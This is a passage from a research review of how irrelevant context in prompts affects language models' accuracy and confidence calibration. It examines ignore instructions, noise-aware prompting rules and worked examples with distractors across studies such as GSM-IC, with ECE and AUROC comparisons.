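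The model needs the second step, checking the flagged sentences, because similarity is an unreliable measure of relevance. In one example, Steve is 5 feet 6 inches tall and grows 6 inches, Mary is 5 feet tall, and the question is how tall Steve is. The filter flags Mary's height, but it also flags Steve's growth, which the model must then recognize as necessary to the answer. The filter could also miss irrelevant sentences, and the model doesn't check sentences that weren't flagged. An on-topic sentence with a familiar name may be similar enough to the rest of the problem to be missed, and such sentences lower accuracy the most in GSM-IC.

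With GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding I3C to ordinary chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by 5.1 and 7.8 points on two 1,000-problem samples of GSM-IC. It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from ignoring distractors, because I3C also added 6.0 points on GSM8K and 9.2 on the competition problems in MATH, where irrelevant conditions are occasional at most. Part of the gain may come from having the model think about the problem in advance. The figures also don't show how much I3C improves on the plain instruction, because the comparison is with ordinary prompting. They are consistent with the view that naming the irrelevant part helps, though I3C requires an extra model call for every flagged condition.

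### The instruction with retrieved passages

Retrieval is a harder setting because a search system selects passages that resemble the question. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) built irrelevant passages of this kind in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?* They first recorded each model's answers to factual questions without any passages. Then they added passages that mentioned a wrong answer without supporting it. For the question of where the basketball player Julius Erving was born, one passage describes a memorable game he played in Baltimore. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the passages and was instructed not to claim or hint that the wrong answer was correct.

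The models then chose between their earlier answer, the wrong answer from the passage, and "I'm not sure". On questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to the wrong answer in 5.5% of cases when the passage was about another subject and in 22.5% when it was closely related. For GPT-4 Turbo, the rates were 8.2% and 15.0%. GPT-3.5 Turbo also chose "I'm not sure" 72% of the time with unrelated passages but only 28% of the time with related ones. This choice is at best a rough signal of uncertainty, because in a sample of its "I'm not sure" replies to unrelated passages, most explained that the passage had no details about the question, which may not reflect doubt about the answer.

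Wu, Xie and colleagues tested remedies by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo seven passages at once: a gold passage, a text the model had earlier written from memory, and five irrelevant passages, including three of the closely related kind. Adding the sentence "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" reduced answer switching only marginally. Telling the model to think step by step increased it, because the model reasoned from the misleading passages.

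This is the clearest reported failure of the instruction, but there are two reasons to be careful with it. First, the instruction may have had little to repair, since GPT-3.5 Turbo switched in only 5.5% of PopQA cases in a similar test with three irrelevant passages and one relevant one. Second, the test measures only switches to the distractor's answer, not accuracy, so a model that sticks to a wrong belief does well. Asked who founded Åkerö Castle, GPT-3.5 Turbo with the plain prompt kept its earlier answer, Axel Oxenstierna, which is wrong but does not count as a switch. With the instruction and some labelled examples, it chose Carl Gustaf Wrangel, the name the irrelevant passages suggested. The correct answer, Carl Gustaf Tessin, was among the options both times.

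### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, which might help them notice irrelevant text without being told. They do seem to cope better with maths distractors. In *DAGGER*, distractors cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters from 53.7% to 13.0% on one problem set, while the reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points. The reasoning models also used about five times as many tokens per problem as standard models.

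The losses are larger when there is more distracting text. *Lost in the Noise* tested seven reasoning models on eleven public test sets covering retrieval, reasoning, behaviour and tool use, and most of its distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens. The average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8 on clean prompts to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with unrelated chat history and 48.0 with hard negatives. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 72.0 to 50.2 with hard negatives. Many of these scores count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so they are not comparable with the single-answer accuracies on GSM-IC.

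As distractors became more similar to the question, the models wrote longer chains of thought but got fewer answers right. A second study, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), varied the number of distractors in synthetic maths problems and found that errors grew roughly as a power law, and faster on problems that needed more steps. A test with one irrelevant sentence and two steps of arithmetic is therefore close to the easiest case for any remedy.

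*Lost in the Noise* also tried a prompting remedy on three of the smaller models. This was Corpus-in-Context prompting, a format meant to help a model find and use the right passages in a large collection, so the results bear on the ignore instruction only indirectly. The study concludes that prompting rarely helps and often does harm. Its own averages are a little kinder than that, with five rises and four falls across three models and three kinds of distractor, although four of the rises are of 0.6 points or less:

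| Model | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.7 to 34.8 | 34.8 to 32.6 | 24.6 to 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.6 to 12.0 | 23.0 to 16.7 | 6.3 to 14.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.5 to 45.6 | 49.4 to 48.6 | 41.6 to 42.2 |

Nearly all of the one large rise, from 6.3 to 14.4, comes from a customer-service test on which the model improved only from 0.8% to 3.5%. This small gain has a large effect because the averages are harmonic means, which give the most weight to the lowest scores. On SealQA, a retrieval test, the same model fell from 21.1% to 13.2%.

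Current models follow instructions far better than those of 2023, which could make the ignore instruction more effective, but the older results only weakly support this. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 to follow instructions better, yet with chain-of-thought it recovered about a quarter of its lost accuracy, the same share as code-davinci-002, and with least-to-most prompting it recovered less. If the difficulty is recognising which text is irrelevant, following instructions better will not remove it. A stronger model might recognise more of that text, but it might then ignore it without being told, so the instruction would add little.

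## Does such an instruction also repair confidence?

The closest available test suggests that such an instruction repairs confidence only in part. Liu and colleagues gave four small models the noise-aware prompt, a longer instruction on how to treat irrelevant and conflicting passages. On average, ECE fell in all four models, so their stated confidence came closer to their accuracy. But in three of them, confidence became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. No published test seems to cover how the plain "feel free to ignore" sentence affects confidence; studies of that sentence measured accuracy or answer switching.

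### The rules in the noise-aware prompt

The prompt tells the model to sort three passages into categories. A passage is "highly relevant" if it states or strongly suggests an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. It is merely "relevant" if it shares the question's topic or keywords but can't settle it, and "irrelevant" if it shares neither. The model reasons through the passages one by one and then follows a rule that depends on how many are highly relevant:

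- If there are several, the model checks whether they contradict each other. If they do, it answers from its own knowledge, and if they agree, it gives the answer they support.
- If there is exactly one, the model answers from that passage.
- If there are none, the model answers from its own knowledge.

The model then states its answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

An instruction to ignore irrelevant context doesn't specify what counts as irrelevant or what to do when nothing useful remains. The noise-aware prompt specifies both, but it never instructs the model to be less confident. Each rule ends with a request for the "corresponding confidence score", and the model has to work out what that score should be.

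The rules also have drawbacks. When passages conflict, the model has to set aside the correct passage along with the false ones, so in the question about Maggie Simpson's father it should disregard the passage that names Rigel VII. Liu and colleagues accept this, describing the fallback as a conservative choice for calibration, and don't claim that it is the best way to find the right answer. If a false passage is the only one that states an answer, the conflict rule doesn't apply and the model should rely on that passage. If a question needs facts from two documents and neither states the answer alone, a model that applies the categories strictly could discard both.

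The prompt's rules can only work as intended if the models sort the passages correctly, and they often didn't. To produce training data for a later experiment, Liu and colleagues had the same four models answer HotpotQA questions under almost the same prompt, 16 times per question, and compared their judgments of the passages with the true types. Between 54% and 68% of the readable responses, depending on the model, contained at least one mistake. The error rate per passage was lower, since one wrong judgment was enough to make a response fail. A model that sorted each passage correctly 77% of the time would get all three right in about 46% of responses.

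### Lower ECE but mostly worse discrimination

Liu and colleagues compared the noise-aware prompt with two ordinary ones. The vanilla prompt asks for an answer and a confidence straight away, while the chain-of-thought prompt first asks the model to analyse the question step by step. All three request the final confidence in the same format. Chain-of-thought is the fairer baseline because the noise-aware prompt also asks for step-by-step reasoning.

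Two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are ordinary instruction-tuned models. The other two, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Llama in the tables) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-Qwen), are small reasoning models from DeepSeek. The figures are averages over StrategyQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and Bamboogle, with three passages per question.

| Model | ECE: vanilla | ECE: chain-of-thought | ECE: noise-aware | AUROC: vanilla | AUROC: chain-of-thought | AUROC: noise-aware |
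|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 | 0.377 | 0.314 | 0.605 | 0.591 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.335 | 0.323 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.697 |
| R1-Llama | 0.407 | 0.436 | 0.373 | 0.657 | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| R1-Qwen | 0.437 | 0.474 | 0.388 | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.571 |

ECE was lower than with the vanilla prompt in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but the size of the fall depends on the baseline. For Qwen2.5-7B, chain-of-thought alone accounts for 0.031 of the 0.043 improvement, so the rules added only 0.012.

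AUROC fell in 10 of the 16 combinations, but some of the drops could be due to chance. If each large set has 800 questions, as in the noise experiment, and about 40% of the answers are right, the 95% margin for a change in AUROC is roughly ±0.06 by a standard approximation. R1-Qwen's AUROC fell by about twice that on the three large sets (0.11 to 0.13), to between 0.52 and 0.54, hardly better than guessing. Qwen2.5-7B's fell by 0.07 on StrategyQA and 0.06 on Natural Questions, which is about the size of the margin. R1-Llama's losses on the large sets were all within the margin.

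Llama was the only model whose discrimination improved, and most of its average improvement comes from Bamboogle, the smallest set, where AUROC rose from 0.552 with chain-of-thought to 0.793 with the instruction. That rise is too large to be chance alone, even with a margin of about ±0.13 for 150 questions. But on the two large sets of factual questions, AUROC was practically the same under both prompts (0.645 and 0.642 on HotpotQA, 0.611 and 0.618 on Natural Questions).

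Liu and colleagues read these results more favourably. They take them as support for the rules because the noise-aware prompt had the second-lowest average ECE in three of the four models, behind only their fine-tuned versions. That is a fair reading of the ECE figures, but a user who wants to know which answers to check needs confidence scores that discriminate between right and wrong answers, and the noise-aware prompt did worse at this than the vanilla prompt in three of the four models.

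None of the models came close to good calibration either. The lowest ECE was Llama's 0.314, far above the 0.093 it reached in the noise experiment with only the gold passage. Relative to that clean level, the noise-aware prompt closed about a fifth of the gap left by chain-of-thought. The comparison is rough because some questions in the main test had no passage that stated an answer, which made them harder than the clean ones.

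### More passages and real search results

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the noise passages in the main test, and real search results may be noisy in different ways. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested the prompts with passages retrieved by BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and by Contriever, which ranks them by similarity of meaning. In another test, they raised the number of passages from three to five on Natural Questions and Bamboogle. The table gives the change from the vanilla prompt to the noise-aware prompt.

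| Test and measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | R1-Llama | R1-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five passages, ECE | 0.292 to 0.215 | 0.224 to 0.220 | 0.265 to 0.222 | 0.328 to 0.260 |
| Five passages, AUROC | 0.639 to 0.737 | 0.771 to 0.697 | 0.648 to 0.632 | 0.617 to 0.551 |
| Contriever, ECE | 0.472 to 0.318 | 0.517 to 0.336 | 0.429 to 0.409 | 0.548 to 0.531 |
| Contriever, AUROC | 0.616 to 0.655 | 0.615 to 0.632 | 0.684 to 0.633 | 0.609 to 0.556 |
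| BM25, ECE | 0.455 to 0.353 | 0.463 to 0.359 | 0.418 to 0.405 | 0.520 to 0.513 |
| BM25, AUROC | 0.641 to 0.644 | 0.655 to 0.651 | 0.668 to 0.636 | 0.606 to 0.548 |

The test with five passages mostly repeats the pattern of the main test. It probably wasn't harder, since ECE under the vanilla prompt was lower than with three passages on the same two question sets.

The results with real search are more interesting because search results seldom contain passages written to support a false answer. The noise is mostly off-topic text, which is closer to ordinary distractor context. The instruction-tuned models improved their ECE by 0.10 to 0.18, and their AUROC stayed the same or rose slightly. The reasoning models improved their ECE by no more than 0.02 and lost 0.03 to 0.06 of AUROC, so the prompt seems to have done them more harm than good.

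The effect also varied with the type of question. With Contriever, AUROC on HotpotQA rose for all four models, by about 0.10 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B. A search may well miss one of the two documents that a HotpotQA question needs. A model that has to check whether any passage states an answer might then detect the gap and lower its confidence.

Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, is arguably the most realistic of the tests, and it is where the prompt did worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.22 in all eight comparisons, which covered four models and two search methods. In the worst case, R1-Qwen with Contriever, AUROC dropped from 0.752 to 0.535. Calibration also worsened in that case, with ECE rising from 0.587 to 0.614.

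### Why discrimination might fall

The rules may encourage a model to base its confidence on the rule it has just applied. In one response from the study, a model following these rules had to name the party of the American president who entered the Paris Agreement. It found one passage saying that Barack Obama was a Democrat, set aside a passage about sourdough bread, noted that only one passage was highly relevant, and answered with 100% confidence. The answer was right, but the same steps would lead to 100% confidence even if the one highly relevant passage were false.

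An invented example shows how this could lower both ECE and AUROC. A model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, and its confidence is higher on average for those answers. It states 100% confidence in 30 of its right answers and 30 of its wrong ones, and 80% in the rest. ECE is 0.52 and AUROC is 0.625. Under the new prompt it gives the same answers, but states 50% when the passages conflict and 100% when they don't. Suppose the passages conflict for half of the questions, and the model gets 20 right in each half. ECE falls to 0.35 because the model now states lower confidence in half of its answers. AUROC falls to 0.5 because whether the passages conflict is unrelated to whether the answer is right, and the stated confidence no longer includes the earlier signal that partly separated right answers from wrong ones.

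Whether this happened in the real models is unknown. One could test it by grouping the answers by the rule the model applied and measuring how much confidence varied within each group. Little variation would mean that the rule determined the confidence.

Another, less worrying possibility is that the prompt mainly corrected low-confidence errors, which could lower AUROC even if the model's confidence in its remaining errors did not change. Only comparing the model's answers to the same questions under both prompts could show whether this happened.

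*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) gives some evidence that confidence can shift without becoming more informative. It traced inflated verbalized confidence in instruction-tuned models to a small set of internal components that raise the stated number whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting these components reduced overconfidence and worked best at moderate strength, possibly because stronger adjustment disrupted other parts of the model that help estimate confidence. If a prompt acts mainly on the same components, it could lower stated confidence for all answers, which would reduce ECE but leave AUROC unchanged. The study did not test prompts against distractors, so this is only a possible mechanism, and it wouldn't explain a loss of AUROC like R1-Qwen's.

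A poor confidence figure may come with a convincing explanation. Four PhD-level annotators rated responses to 40 questions for qualities such as transparent reasoning and readability. Responses produced with the noise-aware prompt ranked second, behind those from the fine-tuned models. The annotators did not judge how well the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and a reader who sees each passage classified might trust the confidence figure at the end too much.

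### Better answers or lower confidence?

Llama's ECE fell from 0.411 to 0.314. This could mean that about 10 more answers in 100 were right, or that accuracy did not improve and average confidence dropped by about 10 points. We would need accuracy under the noise-aware prompt to know which, but the accuracy comparison that Liu and colleagues describe is between the vanilla prompt and their fine-tuned models.

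There is reason to think that lower confidence contributed to the drop in ECE. The conflict rule tells the model to ignore the passages and answer from memory, and small models retain few obscure facts. Liu and colleagues say that the rule may lower confidence without correcting the answer, and that it is meant to do so. When fine-tuned to follow the same rules, Llama was about 5 points less accurate than with the vanilla prompt, although the other three models gained between 1 and 2 points. If the prompt alone also lowered Llama's accuracy by 5 points, and the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have fallen by about 15 points to produce the observed ECE.

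Lower confidence can be an improvement. If a model is right 40% of the time but its stated confidence is 80%, its confidence should be lower. But lowering confidence is different from resisting the distractor, and a developer would want to know which one the prompt does. None of the tests above compares the prompts on gold passages alone, so we also don't know whether the noise-aware prompt makes a model underconfident when there is no noise.

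It is also unclear how much of the improvement has to do with irrelevant text. Counterfactual passages did far more damage than irrelevant ones in the noise experiment, and the main test includes both, so the prompt could improve the average mainly by handling contradictions. The nearest thing to a breakdown uses answers from the fine-tuned models. Liu and colleagues started with Llama's answers under the vanilla prompt, which had an ECE of 0.411, and replaced one group of them at a time:

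| Highly relevant passages per question | ECE after replacing this group |
|---|---|
| Two or more | 0.336 |
| Exactly one | 0.377 |
| None | 0.347 |

A gold passage surrounded by irrelevant text falls in the group with exactly one highly relevant passage, and replacing that group lowered ECE the least. The same was true for Qwen2.5-7B. The groups may differ in size, which would affect the figures, and fine-tuned models may not behave like prompted ones. Still, these results suggest that the rules help more with conflicting or missing evidence than with ignoring irrelevant passages beside a good one.

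### General prompt formats

Liu and colleagues used real search results to compare three general prompt formats that don't mention noise: vanilla, chain-of-thought and a multi-step format in which the model states a confidence after every step and at the end. Average ECE ranged from 0.402 to 0.577 across the 24 combinations of model, search method and format.

Step-by-step reasoning lowered ECE slightly in both instruction-tuned models and raised it slightly in both reasoning models, which already reason at length. The multi-step format, which asks for confidence more often, lowered ECE in four of eight comparisons with the vanilla prompt and raised it in the other four. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, got worse in all eight. With Contriever, Llama's AUROC dropped from 0.599 to 0.418, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones.

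In the tests with real search results, the noise-aware prompt brought the ECE of both instruction-tuned models below 0.4, which the general formats didn't do. However, this comparison is across separate experiments, and results for nominally the same method varied between them. With Contriever and the vanilla prompt, Llama's ECE was 0.531 in the comparison of formats and 0.472 in the test of the noise-aware prompt. That gap of 0.06 is as large as some of the improvements, so comparisons within a single experiment are safer.

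### What this implies for the plain ignore instruction

On GSM-IC with chain-of-thought prompting, distractors lowered the accuracy of code-davinci-002 by 22.6 points, and the ignore instruction then raised it by 5.4. If the model was overconfident throughout and its average confidence didn't change, its ECE would have fallen by 0.054, entirely because more answers were right. It would be as confident in its remaining errors as before. This is a rough calculation rather than a measured result, and the assumption about confidence may be wrong, but it shows that a small gain in accuracy can't do much for calibration by itself.

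*Reasoning Shift* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that confidence would adjust by itself. The experimenters took partly finished solutions, cut off the last 64 tokens, and asked the model how confident it was in each solution, with and without additional context in the prompt. On average, the same reasoning received a higher confidence score with the extra context, so solution quality can't explain the difference.

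An instruction that leaves the distractor in place might restore a model's answers without restoring its confidence. The model could reason exactly as it would on the clean prompt and still state a higher confidence because the extra text is there. *Reasoning Shift* did not include an ignore instruction in this comparison, so such an instruction might still counteract the effect. A simple test would be to show the model the same finished reasoning with the distractor, with the distractor and the instruction, and with neither, and ask for its confidence each time.

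How the experimenter asks for confidence could matter as much as the instruction. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain, though none involved distractors. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number, where it nearly always chose 5, the value for "certain". Liu and colleagues asked for a number in every test, so some of the overconfidence they measured may come from the number format. Advice about irrelevant passages would not remove that part.

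The choice of confidence measure could even reverse the answer. In *Lost in the Noise*, more distractors made token probabilities less certain, whereas in the noise experiment, irrelevant passages raised stated confidence. An instruction that lowers stated confidence might bring the two measures closer together, and one that helps the model ignore distractors might raise its token-level confidence. A study that reported only one measure would not show how both changed.

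Results on larger models would be the most useful addition. Liu and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, mainly because fine-tuning larger ones costs too much. The noise-aware prompt needs no fine-tuning, so anyone with access to a commercial model can try it. A stronger model should be better at sorting the passages and should have more reliable knowledge to fall back on, so the rules may work better for it. But its confidence may also be better calibrated to begin with, so the rules could do more harm if they override it, as they may have done for the reasoning models on Natural Questions.

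## What do worked examples containing distractors change?

In Shi and colleagues' tests, one worked example containing an irrelevant sentence recovered roughly a fifth to a quarter of the accuracy that code-davinci-002 had lost to distractors. A later test with harder distractors showed no gain. No published study seems to have measured how such examples affect a model's confidence. Examples without distractors often raise both confidence and accuracy, and on some reasoning questions they raise confidence much more than accuracy.

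### Building the example

Shi and colleagues placed one solved problem before the real question. In the example, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many apples they have together. The solution finds that Anna has 7 apples, then adds 5 and 7 to get 12. For the version with a distractor, the researchers inserted "Liz has 4 peaches" before the example's question and left the solution unchanged.

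The solution never mentions Liz or explains that peaches aren't apples, so the model has to infer from the omission that some sentences can be ignored. In the program version, the code defines variables for Elsa's and Anna's apples but not for Liz's peaches. The two prompts differ only in the sentence about Liz's peaches, so any change in accuracy comes from it.

The table shows accuracy on GSM-IC. "Both" means the example with the distractor plus the ignore instruction, and macro accuracy again counts only problems that the model solved in every variant.

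| Method | Ordinary example | Example with distractor | Both | Share recovered, example and both | Macro accuracy, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 72.4% | 76.8% | 78.1% | 19%, 25% | 6%, 14%, 17% |
| Least-to-most | 77.5% | 80.7% | 82.8% | 19%, 32% | 18%, 28%, 28% |
| Program | 54.4% | 62.2% | 63.2% | 27%, 31% | 5%, 9%, 12% |

With chain-of-thought, the instruction alone reached 77.8%, and adding the example gained almost nothing. The two remedies probably correct many of the same errors. With program prompts, the example added 7.8 points and the instruction only 2.3. Perhaps a model writing code tends to turn every sentence of the problem into a line of code, and the example shows it that a sentence can be skipped, but nobody has tested this explanation.

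The chain-of-thought gains were largest on two-step problems, like the apples example. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 79.8% on these problems, but only from 70.8% to 72.4% on longer ones. The difference may be due to chance, because the other two methods gained about as much on long problems as on short ones.

All these results depend on a single worked example, a problem about apples, and a different example might have worked better or worse. Studies of few-shot prompts (prompts with a few worked examples) now usually average over many choices of example. For instance, *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) repeats most of its tests with ten random seeds.

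### Clean problems and longer prompts

The example with the distractor did little harm on clean problems. Compared with the ordinary example, it changed accuracy on GSM8K by −1.2 to +2.1 points, depending on the method, and raised accuracy on SVAMP by 0.3 to 2.7 points.

More examples do not always help, though. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the four longer examples that raised accuracy on clean problems also raised it on two-step problems with distractors, from 73.6% to 78.0%. On longer problems with distractors, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.4%, but this drop is too small to mean much because it comes from variants of only 40 problems. When the prompt also included the ignore instruction, the gap on longer problems was wider, with 76.0% accuracy for one example and 70.6% for four.

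If the cause is overfitting, as Shi and colleagues suggest, the content of the examples matters. Four examples with solutions that each ignored an irrelevant sentence might have helped where four ordinary ones hurt, but Shi and colleagues don't report results for such a prompt. The four ordinary examples were also longer than the original one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of number and length.

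### Harder distractors

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested worked examples against a subtler kind of distractor. Its GSM-NoOp problems contain a clause that seems to affect the calculation but doesn't. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

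The standard prompt had eight ordinary GSM8K examples. The researchers then tried two replacements:

- Eight versions of the same question, with different numbers and without the extra clause. The model then had the full chain of reasoning in front of it eight times.
- Eight different GSM-NoOp questions, each with its own irrelevant clause and a solution that ignores it. This is Shi and colleagues' remedy with more examples and harder distractors.

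Neither set of examples recovered the loss. With the first set, accuracy stayed within its normal variation. With the second, Llama-3-8B did not improve and Microsoft's Phi-3 did slightly worse.

One odd exception was that some models that were weaker on ordinary maths problems did much better when given eight versions of the same question as examples. A plausible reason is that they copied the reasoning in the examples more literally, which works when the only new element is a clause to ignore. If so, their success is weak evidence that they recognised the clause as irrelevant.

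The difference between the two studies probably comes from what the examples can teach. Liz's peaches belong to someone else, so a model can learn the fairly simple habit of leaving out other people's quantities. The small kiwis are Oliver's own, and to count them the model must understand that size doesn't matter here. In another problem the distracting clause might concern a discount, and knowing that the size of kiwis is irrelevant wouldn't help. However, the results for the second set of examples cover only two small models from 2024, and stronger models may generalize better.

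Demonstrations may work best when the same distractor appears every time. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) had models predict students' grades from facts such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time correlated at 0.73 with the real grades, while several other facts had little or no correlation. Without examples, Claude Opus 4 relied more on sleep and stress the longer it reasoned. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students and their grades, all the models made smaller errors, and Opus 4 kept relying on study time.

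Those examples list the same kinds of facts about every student, so they contain evidence about which facts predict grades. The models improved by looking for students similar to the one in question. A stray passage in a search result usually appears only once, so examples can't provide the same kind of evidence about it.

The same study had a counting task closer to ordinary distractor context. The model has to count the fruits in a prompt that lists an apple and an orange alongside irrelevant probabilities or code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length about the version with probabilities. The main results include examples only for the grade task, so it is unclear whether a few solved counting problems would have prevented the decline.

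Newer models have less lost accuracy to recover with simpler distractors like GSM-IC's. Gema and colleagues found that reasoning models stayed accurate on GSM-IC even when they reasoned for longer. In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in maths problems, both with and without adding an irrelevant sentence. Across nine languages and without worked examples, adding the sentence lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points for five commercial models from 2025 and by 2.8 to 4.5 points for five open models. Changing the numbers usually lowered accuracy more.

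Examples with distractors can also hurt. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, added irrelevant details to correct examples and kept the real question fixed. In one maths example, 4 marbles weigh 50 kg, 7 more bring the total weight to 100 kg, and the question is still how many marbles there are. As in the apples problem, the reasoning and answer stay the same. Qiu and colleagues define the utility of example $i$ in a set $D$ as the error it prevents:

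$$U_Q(i) = R_Q(D \setminus i) - R_Q(D)$$

Here $R_Q(D)$ is the error rate on questions of type $Q$ when the prompt contains the examples $D$, and $D \setminus i$ is $D$ without example $i$. The utility depends on $Q$, so an example that helps on questions with distractors can have negative utility on clean ones. The researchers report that accuracy fell substantially across sentiment, logic and maths tasks, especially for smaller models, harder tasks and prompts with more altered examples.

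This conflicts somewhat with Shi and colleagues' finding that accuracy holds on problems without distractors, though the models and examples differ. Developers using small models should probably not assume that it holds.

Training a model on problems that contain distractors may help more than showing it such problems in the prompt. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* found that models trained on maths problems with irrelevant context resisted distractors better than models trained on clean problems, and that training on the hardest distractors worked best. Hard distractors might also make worked examples in the prompt more effective, but the GSM-NoOp result gives little reason to expect a large effect.

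### How ordinary examples affect confidence

The evidence on confidence comes from studies of ordinary examples. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of examples from zero to eight and measured confidence as the probability of the answer token. These are some of its results for Meta's LLaMA-30B on film-review sentiment (SST-2), multiple-choice common-sense questions (Commonsense QA) and StrategyQA.

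| Examples in the prompt | SST-2: accuracy | SST-2: ECE | Commonsense QA: accuracy | Commonsense QA: ECE | StrategyQA: accuracy | StrategyQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% | 0.083 | 35.6% | 0.048 | 45.0% | 0.204 |
| 1 | 93.0% | 0.163 | 58.9% | 0.232 | 61.9% | 0.154 |
| 4 | 96.4% | 0.112 | 64.4% | 0.283 | 67.2% | 0.161 |
| 8 | 96.4% | 0.080 | 65.3% | 0.289 | 66.5% | 0.152 |

Zhang and colleagues report that, overall, calibration first gets worse and then better as examples are added. Calibration follows this pattern on SST-2, but it gets worse and stays worse on Commonsense QA, and it improves with the first example on StrategyQA.

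The rise in ECE also has different causes. On SST-2 with one example, the model was wrong only 7% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of an ECE of 0.163. The rest must be underconfidence. The example raised accuracy a lot, and confidence didn't rise enough to match.

On Commonsense QA, the problem was overconfidence. Without examples, average confidence was at most about 40%, because it can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. With four examples it was about 93%, assuming the model was overconfident throughout, which fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that nearly all its answers had a confidence above 80%. Confidence therefore rose by more than 50 points, while accuracy rose by 29.

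The distractors in the examples don't account for all of this. On the reasoning sets, the examples also showed the model how to write an explanation before answering, and Zhang and colleagues found that calibration got much worse after long written reasoning. The first example also shows the model the answer format, and this concentrates probability on the permitted answers even if the model has learned nothing about the question.

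More worryingly, the number of high-confidence wrong answers in a sample from Commonsense QA tended to grow as Zhang and colleagues added examples. One question was what you would do if you were curious but blind and paralysed. The right answer was "analyse", but LLaMA-30B gave "go somewhere" a probability of 97%.

*Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) found a related pattern. More examples lowered ECE but did not lower the macro-average calibration error (MacroCE), which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. With average confidence $\mu_1$ on right answers and $\mu_0$ on wrong ones, it is

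$$\mathrm{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[(1-\mu_1) + \mu_0\bigr]$$

The formula for MacroCE doesn't include accuracy, so a gain in accuracy alone can lower an overconfident model's ECE but not its MacroCE. *Fact-and-Reflection* offers the explanation that examples make a model more reliable on questions it can answer, but may also raise its confidence on questions it can't.

A fall in uncertainty can be justified. *Uncertainty Unveiled* (2025) tested Mistral-7B on AG News, a news classification dataset. With 128 examples in the prompt instead of four, the model was less uncertain on 78.8% of the questions. Those questions added 12.5 points to its accuracy, so much of the extra confidence was presumably justified.

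The content of the examples matters too. On SST-2, Zhang and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight different examples and got an accuracy of 95.4% and an ECE of 0.064. Repeating one example eight times gave 82.0% and 0.111. A developer who wants to demonstrate how to handle distractors should therefore use different problems, not just one problem with the details changed.

### Whether solved examples teach certainty

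An ordinary demonstration always reaches a correct answer. The apples solution ends by stating that the answer is 12, with no hint that a solver might be unsure which sentences are relevant. A model that imitates such demonstrations may learn to ignore irrelevant text, but it may also learn to sound certain even when it has failed to ignore that text.

If a worked example includes a confidence figure, the model may copy it. A prompt in which every solution ends with 100% confidence gives no information about when to state 60%. Leaving the figure out avoids the copying, but then the example doesn't show the model how to express doubt.

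This side effect is inferred rather than measured, but even a small one could cancel the calibration benefit. The distractor example raised chain-of-thought accuracy by 4.4 points on GSM-IC. If the model was overconfident throughout, a 4.4-point rise in average confidence would leave its ECE unchanged.

The opposite could also happen, since an example that gets a model to leave out Liz's peaches might remove a confident error. Telling the two apart would require checking the model's confidence on the questions it still gets wrong.

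### An example that also shows doubt

Demonstrations could show when a distractor is a reason for doubt and when it isn't. The set below is based on the apples problem, and its examples and confidence figures are invented.

| Sentence added to the problem | What the solution shows | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 7 | 12 | 97% |
| Liz has 4 peaches | The question is about apples, so the peaches don't matter | 12 | 97% |
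| Liz has 4 apples | "They" probably includes Liz, but it could mean only Elsa and Anna | 16 | 65% |

The second example is as important as the third. If every example with an extra sentence had low confidence, the model might learn to doubt any long prompt, which would make its confidence too low when the distractor is harmless. The third example is the kind of ambiguous problem that Shi and colleagues removed from GSM-IC by replacing unclear pronouns with names.

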